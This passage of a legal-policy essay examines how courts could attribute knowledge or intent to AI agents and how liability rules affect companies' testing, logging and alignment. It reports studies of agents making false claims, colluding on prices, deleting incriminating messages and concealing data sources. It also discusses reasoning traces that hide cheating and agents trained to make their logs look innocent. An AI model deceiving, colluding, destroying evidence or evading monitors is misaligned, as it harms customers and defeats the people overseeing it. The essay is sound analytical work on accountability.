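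*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) tested that impression on 2,583 emails that agents in the shared markets sent each other. An AI judge, aided by the simulator's records, classified 12.6% of the emails as false, manipulative, collusive or threatening. About two thirds of those contained a false factual claim. A second AI judge then looked for bad intent in the reasoning before each email. It found explicit intent in 33 of the 218 cases with reasoning available, mostly cases of collusion. It found none in the 131 false claims it checked, and judges using two other companies' models found it in only four and five of those claims. Li and colleagues conclude that intent was "neither established nor excluded".

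Soltes's reading is therefore much stronger for price-fixing than for lying. An agent that considers coordinating prices, emails a competitor to propose it and later notes that the plan worked has left the kind of record that would convict a human manager. With a false statement, it is much harder to rule out a mistake. Some agents falsely claimed to have made payments. The banking tool could have shown that all 137 of these claims were false, and in 73% of cases the agent had checked it within the previous simulated day. That would look damning for a human clerk, but the agents were not detectably more accurate when they had checked a relevant record just before making a claim. A log entry showing that an agent opened a record is therefore weak evidence that it knew what the record said.

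Broken promises are weak evidence too. A person who makes a promise with no intention of keeping it can commit fraud, but the agents kept only 31.5% of the 467 promises to send money or goods that they made in emails the judge considered harmless. Breaking an agreement immediately is stronger evidence. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that in a July 2026 simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to agree on a minimum price and then immediately undercut them. Undercutting requires the agent to act and brings it an obvious gain, whereas an agent can miss a delivery because it forgot.

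The audit by Li and colleagues covered only emails between agents, not refunds. In the Harvard study, agents paid for the text they generated, so thinking about a complaint cost money. The logs show that some agents decided refunds carefully at first but later dismissed most requests, often without review. A late refusal might have no reasoning attached, but an earlier entry in which the agent decided to stop reviewing complaints would be useful evidence. That decision would resemble wilful blindness if the agent also had reason to believe that many of the complaints were valid.

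The simulation shows something close to intent for some of the cartels, and text that resembles intent for some of the others. Soltes's comparison with mens rea also assumes that the text reflects the agent's real reasons.

### Do reasoning traces give the real reasons?

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions to test whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, the hint appeared in its reasoning only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1.

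A trace that doesn't mention wrongdoing is therefore poor evidence that the agent didn't know about it. In Rivasseau's experiment, agents deleted the messages in 105 of 160 runs. They reasoned openly about the fraud or violence in 85 of these and gave little or no explanation in the other 20. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite deleted messages in all ten of its runs but reasoned openly in only three. The model had the same information every time, so it would be odd for a court to find that it knew about the crime in three runs but not in the other seven.

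Incriminating text deserves more weight, especially if it describes a fact that the agent then hides. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collects incidents from outside the laboratory, including one in which Google's Gemini mentioned that a user had worked with Alembic. When the user asked about this, Gemini's reasoning included a plan to conceal that the information came from stored personal data, and its answer called the remark a logical inference. An innocent mistake is unlikely because the reasoning identified the true source and the answer followed the plan. The paper reports no clear cases of unfaithful reasoning, but such cases would be hard to notice without an experiment.

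Investigators also need to read traces in context. In a competition case, a lawyer might search for the word "punish" to find threats against a competitor that cut its prices. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) covers 382,700 notes and traces from trading agents that had no instructions to collude. "Punish" appears in them 48 times, always about how the market would respond.

Training can make reasoning traces less revealing. Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that when OpenAI researchers penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it. A court would therefore want to know whether the developer had trained the model to produce acceptable-looking reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

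### Changing one fact

Rerunning an agent can show what affects its behaviour even when its reasoning doesn't mention it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), twelve models acted as a purchasing agent for a company. Most always obeyed a strictly worded rule when they had no incentive to break it, but all complied less when the rule gave details of the penalty. These details must have affected their choices, perhaps because they made the penalty look like a price for breaking the rule.

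The same method can test whether an agent knew that a statement was false. Suppose a shop's agent tells customers that a water filter removes lead, although a laboratory report in its files shows that the filter doesn't. Investigators run 200 copies of the agent with the original report and 200 with a version in which the filter passes, changing nothing else.

If the agent makes the claim in 180 runs with the passing report and 60 with the failing one, the report clearly affects what it tells customers. This rules out the excuse that the agent couldn't open or understand the file. It doesn't prove that the agent lied in the 60 runs, because it may have overlooked the report.

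If the agent makes the claim 180 times with either report, the result is ambiguous, because the agent may never have taken in the report or may have understood it and lied regardless. To tell these apart, investigators could have the shop's safety manager ask copies of the agent with the failing report whether the filter works. If nearly all correctly answer no, the agent can retrieve the truth and gives it to the manager but not to customers, which is good evidence of deceit.

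Reruns are especially useful for detecting concealment, which Kolt found more often than false statements. If the agent doesn't mention the laboratory report in one conversation, that proves little, since an honest seller might not mention it either. But if the agent sends customers the passing report in 150 runs and the failing one in only five, it is probably choosing what to send based on the result.

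A difference like this still doesn't show what the agent was aiming at. It might have withheld the failing report to make a sale, or because it mistook the report for an unfinished draft. Investigators could repeat the comparison without the agent's sales target. If the agent then stopped withholding the report, the target was probably the reason.

Reruns also show what copies tend to do, which may differ from what happened in the original conversation. Most models choose their words partly at random, so identical runs can have different results. In Rivasseau's experiment, Kimi K2 Thinking deleted the messages in five of ten identical runs. Ten runs are too few for a precise estimate, because a model that deletes evidence half the time would delete it in anywhere from two to eight runs in about 98% of ten-run tests. Rivasseau notes that models may also behave differently if they recognise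 a test, so investigators should make the rerun as similar to the original task as possible.

### Measurements inside the model

As a model produces text, it calculates intermediate values called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on activations from answers they know to be honest or deceptive, then apply it to new answers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). When they set the probe's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95–99% of deceptive responses in their tests.

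Even with those figures, a search through all of a company's messages could produce mostly false alarms. If an agent sent 100,000 messages, 100 of them deceptive, the probe would flag at least 95 of the deceptive ones and about 1,000 honest ones, so more than nine out of ten flags would be wrong. The probe would be more useful for checking a single message that other evidence already made suspicious. Even then, an honest message about a disputed sale may look more like a deceptive one than ordinary conversation does, so the false-alarm rate could be well above 1%.

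Probes may also detect something other than deception. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann found that earlier probes for truth could fail when statements contained the word "not". Researchers can get stronger evidence by altering the activations and checking whether the message changes, because this tests causation rather than correlation. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which only the developer has for most commercial models.

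### Getting hold of the evidence

Claimants face a similar problem with reasoning traces. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* was written without access to OpenAI's hidden reasoning, and Li and colleagues had only summaries. In the filter case, the developer may have the full trace and the shop may have the instructions, but the customer has only the conversation. European courts can order companies to disclose evidence in product liability cases, but this doesn't help if the company never kept a log.

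The model may also no longer be available. A newer version from the same developer is a poor replacement, because in the vending simulation the rate of misaligned emails varied over four times as much between versions from one developer as between developers' averages. A useful rerun needs the original version with the same prompt, tools and settings, so a claimant should ask early for these to be preserved.

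When many agents work together, one agent's log may contain only part of what happened. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reports that independent investigators found around 1,200 bots communicating on the message board at OpenAI. If one agent had learned that a target was off limits and another had attacked it, investigators would need to know whether the warning reached the attacker. OpenAI also took longer than Hugging Face to realise what was happening, so an outside victim may not know whose logs to ask for.

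### Evidence about the company

To establish what anyone at the company knew, a court would need more than evidence about the agent. It would look at test results, incident reports and system cards, in which developers publish what their tests of a model found. A system card, or research on a developer's own website, can prove that the developer knew about a tendency by a certain date. For example, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026), published on Anthropic's site, describes experiments in which frontier models sabotaged code and assisted fraud. Anthropic would find it hard to claim later that it was unaware of such behaviour.

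As in *Walters*, though, knowing about a tendency is different from knowing about a particular lie. A system card is also weaker evidence against a deployer, whose staff may never have read it. Whether they read it matters less where constructive knowledge is enough, because a court could reasonably expect the shop to have read the card before letting the model talk to customers.

An internal test that closely resembles the later incident is much stronger evidence, particularly if there is a record of who saw the result and what they did next. An incident report can show when staff learned of a problem, although companies may write fewer reports if courts use them as evidence of what staff knew.

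Such records can also help the defence. Fraud rates in Kolt's tests ranged from nearly zero to more than 40% depending on the model, so a shop could show that it had compared models and chosen a safer one. But the test has to match the agent's job. Without added pressure, models recommended fraud in 3.0% of trials when advising a user, included it in 14.7% when drafting a message, and committed it in 21.4% when acting directly. A shop that tested its agent only by asking for advice could honestly record a low rate and still badly underestimate how often the agent would defraud customers.

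## Which attribution standards would give companies reason to build aligned agents?

A company's test results can help or hurt it in court, so the standard courts use to attribute knowledge or intent can affect whether the company tests its AI agents at all. The standard can also affect whether those agents end up aligned, meaning that they pursue what their developers and users want within the limits those people set.

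### Does it pay to test?

Suppose a firm is about to launch an agent that handles customers' refunds and payments. One such agent in ten has a hidden fault that would cause other people $5 million of harm. A test that always finds the fault costs $100,000, and the fix costs $200,000. Since the fix is needed only one time in ten, testing and fixing together cost $120,000 on average. They prevent an average of $500,000 of harm, so the test is worth running. But because the harm falls on other people, testing saves the firm money only if the law would otherwise make it pay for that harm.

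If the firm is liable only for what it actually knew, it is better off not testing. It isn't liable for a fault it hasn't found, whereas testing costs $120,000 and may produce a report that would make it liable if it launched the agent unfixed. Adding wilful blindness to the standard doesn't change this incentive, because the firm would have to believe that a fault was highly probable, and 10% is not a high probability. A firm that launches fifty such agents can be more than 99% sure that at least one is faulty, but a court may, as in *Walters*, ask what the firm believed about the particular agent that did the harm.

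A rule that counts only senior people's knowledge makes it even easier for a company to stay ignorant, because junior staff can run the test and keep the results to themselves. Discussing research by the law professors Jennifer Arlen and Lewis Kornhauser on balancing corporate and individual liability, ProMarket warns that limiting a company's liability to its board or senior management can weaken deterrence.

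The table shows the damages the firm can expect to pay if it doesn't test. Testing saves the firm money wherever the figure is above $120,000.

| Standard | Victims trace every harm to the firm | Victims trace one harm in five |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | $0 | $0 |
| Actual knowledge or wilful blindness | $0 | $0 |
| Negligence, with a duty to test | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| The agent's intent counts as the firm's | $250,000 | $50,000 |
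| Strict liability | $500,000 | $100,000 |

Negligence works here only if a court decides that it was careless not to test. Ayres and Balkin include thorough testing among the duties they would impose on developers, and Mukherjee and Chang note that product liability law already treats sellers as knowing what reasonable testing would have revealed. In an asbestos case, for example, an American appeals court held the manufacturers to an expert's knowledge. Under that rule, the firm gains nothing by staying ignorant. But the court has to work out which tests were available and what they cost, which the firm knows far more about. If the firm persuades the court that a test it skipped was experimental, it avoids liability.

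Under strict liability, the court doesn't need to know anything about tests. The firm uses its own information to compare the cost of testing with the damages it would otherwise pay, and in this example it decides to test.

The figures for the standard based on the agent's own intent assume that a court would find the agent meant to cause the harm in half the cases. That is enough to make testing worthwhile for the firm if victims trace every harm. But the firm has a reason to remove only the faults that a court would call intentional, because under this standard it pays nothing when its agent loses customers' money through clumsy mistakes.

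### When most harm goes untraced

A customer who is told that a shop never refunds opened kettles may never discover that this is untrue. If victims trace only one harm in five, the firm's expected damages under negligence or strict liability fall to $100,000. Testing costs $120,000, so a firm that considered only its own money would skip it.

The usual remedy is to make the firm pay more for the harms that victims do trace. If the harm is *h* and the chance of tracing it is *p*, a penalty of *h*/*p* makes the firm's expected payment *h*. In this example, damages of $25 million for each traced harm bring the expected payment back to $500,000, so testing is worth its cost again.

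This calculation treats the chance of tracing as fixed, but the firm can change it. Suppose the test sometimes misses a fault, and the firm is deciding whether to keep full logs of its agent's actions and report any harm they show. With logs and reports, victims would trace three in five harms instead of one in five. If the penalty stayed the same, each remaining harm would cost the firm three times as much on average. If logging prevents no harm, the firm will avoid it unless logging and reporting cut its penalty by at least two-thirds, or by more if logs are expensive to keep.

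Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argued that holding companies liable for their employees' crimes can discourage them from monitoring employees, because monitoring also makes crimes more likely to be detected. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, give an example. If a company doesn't monitor its staff, five of them break the law and the authorities catch one in five, so the company expects to pay one fine. If it does monitor them, only three break the law, but the authorities catch half, so it expects to pay one and a half fines. Monitoring prevents two offences but leaves the company worse off. Raising the fine doesn't help, because the company would still expect to pay 50% more in fines if it monitored.

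A company's own records can be used against it. Arlen and Kraakman mention the investment firm Princeton Newport, whose trading records led the government to suspect an employee. The government later found evidence of alleged wrongdoing by the firm in its documents and taped telephone calls.

### A large penalty with a large discount

Arlen and Kraakman propose charging a high penalty by default and reducing it for companies that monitor, investigate and report properly. In the logging example, a firm without logs would pay $25 million for each harm that victims traced. A firm that kept logs and reported what they showed would pay $5 million divided by three-fifths, or about $8.3 million. With this two-thirds discount, the firm expects to pay $5 million for each harm either way. Logging no longer adds to its expected liability, so the firm will keep logs if they prevent enough harm to justify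 their cost.

The discount has to apply to a penalty well above the harm. If the law instead cut ordinary compensation by two-thirds, the firm would pay less than $1.7 million for a $5 million harm, and the victims would bear the rest. A discounted penalty of $8.3 million is still enough to compensate them in full.

A second problem is that a firm that finds a harm in its logs may do better by staying silent. If it reports the harm, it pays $8.3 million for certain. If it stays silent and there is a one-in-five chance that somebody else will find out, it expects to pay a fifth of $25 million, or $5 million. Reporting would be worthwhile only if the penalty for silence were more than about $41.7 million. Arlen and Kraakman therefore require the discount to be large enough to induce both monitoring beforehand and reporting afterwards.

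The discounted penalty also gives the firm a reason to prevent the harm that remains after testing. Suppose the test misses one fault in five, so a firm that spends $116,000 on testing and fixes still causes an average of $100,000 of harm. If the agent would earn the firm $150,000 and benefit nobody else, launching it does more harm than good, because the costs total $216,000. Under negligence, a firm that has tested properly owes nothing for the remaining harm and launches anyway, whereas a firm that had to pay for that harm would not launch. The British failure-to-prevent-fraud offence has the same weakness as negligence, because a company with reasonable procedures has a complete defence.

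American judges already use a version of this system. Sentencing guidelines from 1991 reduce fines for companies that have compliance programmes or report their own offences, although Arlen and Kraakman thought the reductions did not reliably encourage monitoring. Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion* reports that Arlen opposes a compliance defence but supports agreements in which prosecutors defer or drop charges. Prosecutors can use such agreements to reward a company for reporting without promising every company with a good compliance manual that it will pay nothing.

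The analysis needs some adjustment for AI agents, because monitoring deters employees mainly through fear of punishment. Kolt cites the law professors Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who observe that a legal penalty deters a robot only if somebody has encoded its cost in the algorithm. Logs would instead prevent harm by helping engineers find what to correct. This could make logs more valuable than employee monitoring, because one correction can fix every copy of the agent. Ignoring running costs, a one-third discount would make logs worth keeping if they prevented half the harm. If they prevented more than two-thirds, the firm would need no discount.

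A simpler approach is to require companies to keep logs. A court could also presume that an agent caused the harm if its deployer had kept no record, much as European courts must presume a defect when a company fails to disclose evidence. Deployers could then no longer lower their expected liability by not keeping records. But the presumption would help only people who already suspected that an agent had harmed them.

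### Do real companies avoid finding out?

Arlen and Kraakman's argument is theoretical and mostly assumes that companies try to maximise profit. The best evidence that companies avoid keeping records comes from cybersecurity. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) drew on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. They found that lawyers now direct companies' responses to data breaches partly to keep the findings confidential, and that this may make future breaches more likely.

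The theft of data on 100 million Capital One customers in 2019 seems to have strengthened this habit. A federal court ordered the bank to give its forensic report to the customers who were suing it. According to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022), lawyers in other cases then became more determined to limit written reports and recommendations from outside investigators. As a result, breached companies learn less from incidents, and insurers can't tell which security measures work.

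That is good evidence that fear of lawsuits affects what companies write down after an incident, but weaker evidence that they would refuse to test a product before launch, when a bad result could still save them from an expensive failure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) sees no reason to expect AI to be immune from the pattern in cybersecurity, where both insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, though this is still a prediction for AI companies. The paper recommends mandatory disclosure and an anonymous database of incidents.

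The behaviour of AI companies in 2026 gives some reason to doubt this. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and published what it found, without any guarantee of a lower penalty. Companies have other reasons to investigate, such as keeping customers and avoiding a worse incident later. Anthropic also knew by then that people would be looking for similar cases. A retailer with a misbehaving refund agent would attract much less attention and might behave more like the firm in the example.

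There is little evidence that discounts for monitoring reduce wrongdoing. Compliance programmes have grown enormously, but ProMarket (2021) listed their effectiveness among subjects needing more study. Researchers have had somewhat more success linking particular kinds of wrongdoing to executives' pay, company performance and powerful chief executives. Arlen and Kraakman cite studies that found more corporate crime where companies rewarded managers for short-term profit. A manager with a bonus for cutting refunds this quarter may care little about a penalty the company will pay in three years.

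### Firms that cannot pay

Liability is a weak incentive for a firm with few assets. If victims trace every harm to a firm with $500,000 in assets, a one-in-ten chance of owing $5 million costs the firm only $50,000 on average, because it goes bankrupt and the rest of the debt goes unpaid. The firm therefore saves money by not testing. Strict liability gives it a financial reason to test only if it has at least $1.2 million in assets. If victims trace only one harm in five and the penalty is $25 million, the firm needs at least $6 million in assets.

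Firms often cannot pay for the harm they cause. Arlen and Kraakman cite a finding that 35.7% of organisations convicted of federal crimes between 1984 and 1990 could not afford to compensate for the harm they had caused. They suggest that the government could sometimes inspect firms' monitoring before anything goes wrong and fine those that fall short. Suppose a regulator inspected one firm in five and imposed a $700,000 fine on each that had launched without testing. An untested launch would then cost a firm $140,000 on average, more than the test itself, and many firms that could not pay $25 million could pay the fine.

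Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes so large that nobody, not even the largest AI companies, could compensate the victims. In Noema, he gives the example of a system that kills a million people. If the damages would already bankrupt the company, it has no financial reason to care whether the harm is even greater.

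Weil proposes making companies pay for the risk of catastrophe when they cause a smaller accident. Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs $50 million, which the company can pay. The same weakness also has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion, which the company can't pay. The catastrophe adds $10 million to the expected harm, but the company would never pay that amount. If the smaller accident happened, a court could add $100 million in punitive damages to the $50 million owed to victims. A 10% chance of paying that extra $100 million costs the company $10 million on average, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe.

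The arithmetic is sound, but a jury would have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. If the true probability is one in a million, the punitive damages should be $10 million, not $100 million. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* suggests that safety researchers do preparatory work for such calculations. Researchers could probably help with narrower questions, such as whether an accident and a possible catastrophe have a common cause, but they are likely to keep disagreeing about the probability of the catastrophe.

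Weil concedes a second difficulty in an exchange on his LessWrong profile page. Companies might work hard to prevent small accidents, which act as warnings, without doing much about the larger risk. For example, a filter that blocked one kind of fraudulent payment might do nothing to stop the same agent from evading human control. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way of preventing the smaller accident would also tend to reduce the larger risk. This limit is sensible, but it gives the court another technical question to decide.

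American law would also have to change. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's own summary, explains that claimants must currently prove negligence and that courts can award punitive damages only in limited circumstances. A company also needs enough money to pay the larger award. Weil's present framework includes strict liability, along with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities (Harvard College, 2026). An insurer that might have to pay $150 million would have a reason to inspect the system first. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that strict liability generally fits well with this kind of supervision by insurers. But insurers can prefer to hire lawyers rather than reduce risk, as they have in cybersecurity.

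Weil (2024) defends this approach in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* against Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think tort law should mainly fill gaps until governments regulate. Weil's view is persuasive for ordinary accidents, because companies know more than regulators about how to prevent them. For catastrophes, the proposal depends on smaller accidents happening first. If the first serious accident is the catastrophe, nobody will have collected punitive damages before it, so only the prospect of paying them could have influenced the company.

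### When liability is too high

Companies may abandon useful agents if they expect to pay for more harm than they cause. For the firm whose test misses one fault in five, testing, fixes and the remaining harm come to $216,000 on average, so it should launch an agent worth $300,000. But if a court multiplies damages by five because it believes victims trace only one harm in five, when they actually trace them all, the firm expects to spend $616,000 and drops the agent.

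The mistake is easy to make because nobody knows how many harms victims never traced. It matters less under negligence, because a firm that has tested properly owes nothing. But if the firm can't tell how much testing a court will expect, it may pay for useless tests as a precaution or decide not to launch.

AI companies sometimes argue that the benefits of their agents are so large that even serious risks are small in comparison. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) warns against trusting a developer's predictions of those benefits when the developer also claims that harm is impossible to predict. Still, the worry about excessive liability is reasonable. An agent that helps people claim refunds may save customers a lot of money that the developer never receives, while strict liability would make the developer pay for every harmful mistake. This matters less when the price customers pay reflects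 most of the benefit.

Too much liability for one kind of product can also change who makes it. Kolt notes that agency law expects more of agents with special skills, which suggests holding an AI agent for accountants to a higher standard than a general-purpose one that does accounts. Kolt worries that OpenAI or Google might then avoid building specialist agents, leaving them to smaller companies that would make them less safely and have less money to pay for accidents.

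### Should the developer or the deployer pay?

The example so far has had one firm, but a developer, a deployer and several suppliers may each control part of an agent. Suppose five companies share liability equally. Each expects to pay $100,000 if nobody tests the agent, so no company acting alone will pay $120,000 for a test, even though it would save the five of them $500,000 in total. They could agree to split the bill, but only if they know about each other and can verify that somebody has run the test.

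Sometimes one company can test far more cheaply than the others. Suppose 1,000 shops rent the same refund agent, and there is a 10% chance that the model has a fault that would cause each shop's customers $5,000 of harm in total. If each shop is liable for the harm to its own customers, it expects to pay $500, so it won't buy a $100,000 test. If the developer is liable for all the harm, it expects to pay $500,000, so it tests once for everybody. Liability for faults in the model itself should therefore fall mostly on the developer.

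Developers shouldn't bear all the liability, because some faults appear only under a particular shop's instructions. A developer can't test every instruction that 1,000 managers might write, but a manager who tells the agent to cut refund costs by a fifth can test that instruction on a few hundred simulated customers. If the shop pays nothing when the instruction causes harm, it has little reason to run the test. The AI LEAD Act would exempt most deployers who haven't modified the system from liability, which would weaken that incentive unless state law still made them pay.

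Kolt proposes dividing liability according to each company's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to pay for it. The first consideration fits the shop example well. The second protects victims if a small shop goes bankrupt, but it could make a rich developer pay for a shop's reckless instructions. A court could partly avoid this by making both liable to the victim and letting the developer recover the shop's share if the shop still has any money.

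Dividing liability by actual control is more dangerous. Kolt quotes a warning that people who are liable for an agent only to the extent that they control it "could avoid liability by failing to control" the programs they operate. A retailer that never looked at its refund agent would then face less liability than one that supervised its agent badly. A court should therefore consider how much control a company could reasonably have had.

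Ayres and Balkin describe a chain in which one company trains a model, a second adapts it and a third offers it to the public, each with duties that depend on its role. The agent's user is also part of this chain. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* discusses a developer who blames a user for jailbreaking the model (tricking it into ignoring its safeguards). The paper would accept this defence only for sophisticated attacks. Otherwise, a developer could leave its safeguards weak and blame whoever got past them.

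### A duty to build law-following agents

Suppose a company makes its agent perfectly loyal and tells it to maximise profit. The agent finds an illegal way to earn $2 million that would cost other people $5 million. If victims have a one-in-five chance of tracing the harm, the company expects to pay $1 million in damages and comes out ahead, so a loyal agent that can calculate this will break the law.

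O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that obey the law only because breaking it might harm their principals. A henchman may still obey most laws most of the time, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped by the police. A human employee may have other reasons to obey, such as respect for the law or fear of prison. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to place duties directly on AI agents, without making them legal persons, and to require companies to design agents that refuse to break important laws even for a principal's benefit.

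If damages were always *h*/*p* and companies could always pay, the duty would matter less. The henchman in the example would expect its company to pay the full $5 million and would turn down the $2 million. O'Keefe and colleagues think liability falls short in practice because lawbreaking by agents can be hard to detect, causation can be hard to prove, companies can arrange their affairs so that there is nothing to collect, and governments have legal immunities. In their example, an AI prison warden lies to staff to stop a prisoner from receiving his medicine. The prisoner could sue a human warden, but the AI is not a person he can sue, and the state may be immune.

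The sample rules cover four stages of an agent's life. A developer would have to take reasonable care to make the agent law-following. Knowingly possessing an agent that was not law-following would be unlawful, with exceptions. A deployer would be strictly liable if its agent was not law-following, while a user would be liable only for knowingly using such an agent. Three of these rules use the familiar standards and create the same incentives, such as a user's incentive to avoid finding out whether an agent is law-following.

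The stronger version is to require proof before deployment, which removes the option of staying ignorant. O'Keefe and colleagues are most confident about this for government agents. They are unsure what to require of private companies, because an approval system could slow innovation and restrict personal freedom. As milder options, they suggest that developers disclose which laws their agents are told to follow and how reliably the agents follow them. A court could also let a person cancel a contract that a henchman had tricked them into making. This takes away the company's gain, so it works even if the company has no money.

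Building a law-following agent is harder than requiring one. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current alignment methods frequently fail, so a developer could take all reasonable care and still produce an agent that breaks the law. They would not require agents to obey every law, and would let them take some legal risks, as people do. An agent could try to predict how a court would rule, but it would have to ignore its own ability to hide evidence or bribe the judge. Many offences also require a particular state of mind, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how to decide whether an agent had it.

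An agent can follow the law and still behave badly. Pricing agents that keep prices high without any agreement may not be breaking the law, and an agent could obey every law while ignoring what its user wanted. The duty is therefore best seen as a minimum, which other kinds of liability would have to supplement.

### Training an agent to hide the fault

Each of these standards gives a company a reason to remove misconduct, but also a reason to make it harder to find. Suppose a fault would cause $5 million of harm, victims trace one harm in five, and the penalty is $25 million. If the company does nothing, it expects to pay $5 million. Fixing the fault costs $3 million. For $50,000, the company could instead retrain the agent so that its messages and logs look innocent, which halves the chance of tracing the harm. It would then expect to pay $2.55 million in total, less than the cost of the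 fix.

A firm can train an agent to hide misconduct without anyone planning it. Engineers may penalise the agent whenever a monitor flags misbehaviour, and stop when the monitor no longer flags any. OpenAI's experiment on penalising a model's reasoning about cheating shows that training can hide misconduct. Liability might push companies towards this kind of training, but that is a prediction, because courts have not yet applied most of these standards to an AI agent.

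Attributing the agent's own intent to the company is the standard most vulnerable to gaming. If the company is liable only when a court finds evidence that the agent meant to deceive, its cheapest response may be to build an agent that never writes anything resembling a plan. Negligence is also vulnerable if the duty is to pass a known test, because the company can train the agent on that test. If companies must prove before deployment that an agent follows the law, a model that recognises the test could pass it and then behave differently once deployed.

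Strict liability is harder to cheat in this way because the customer has still lost money even if the log looks innocent, but it depends on the customer noticing the loss. A regulator could help by keeping some tests secret and by checking with a random sample of customers, who might remember what the agent told them. Developers could also keep at least one monitor out of training so that the agent doesn't learn how to pass it. If that monitor keeps detecting misconduct after the others have stopped, the firm has probably hidden the fault instead of fixing it.
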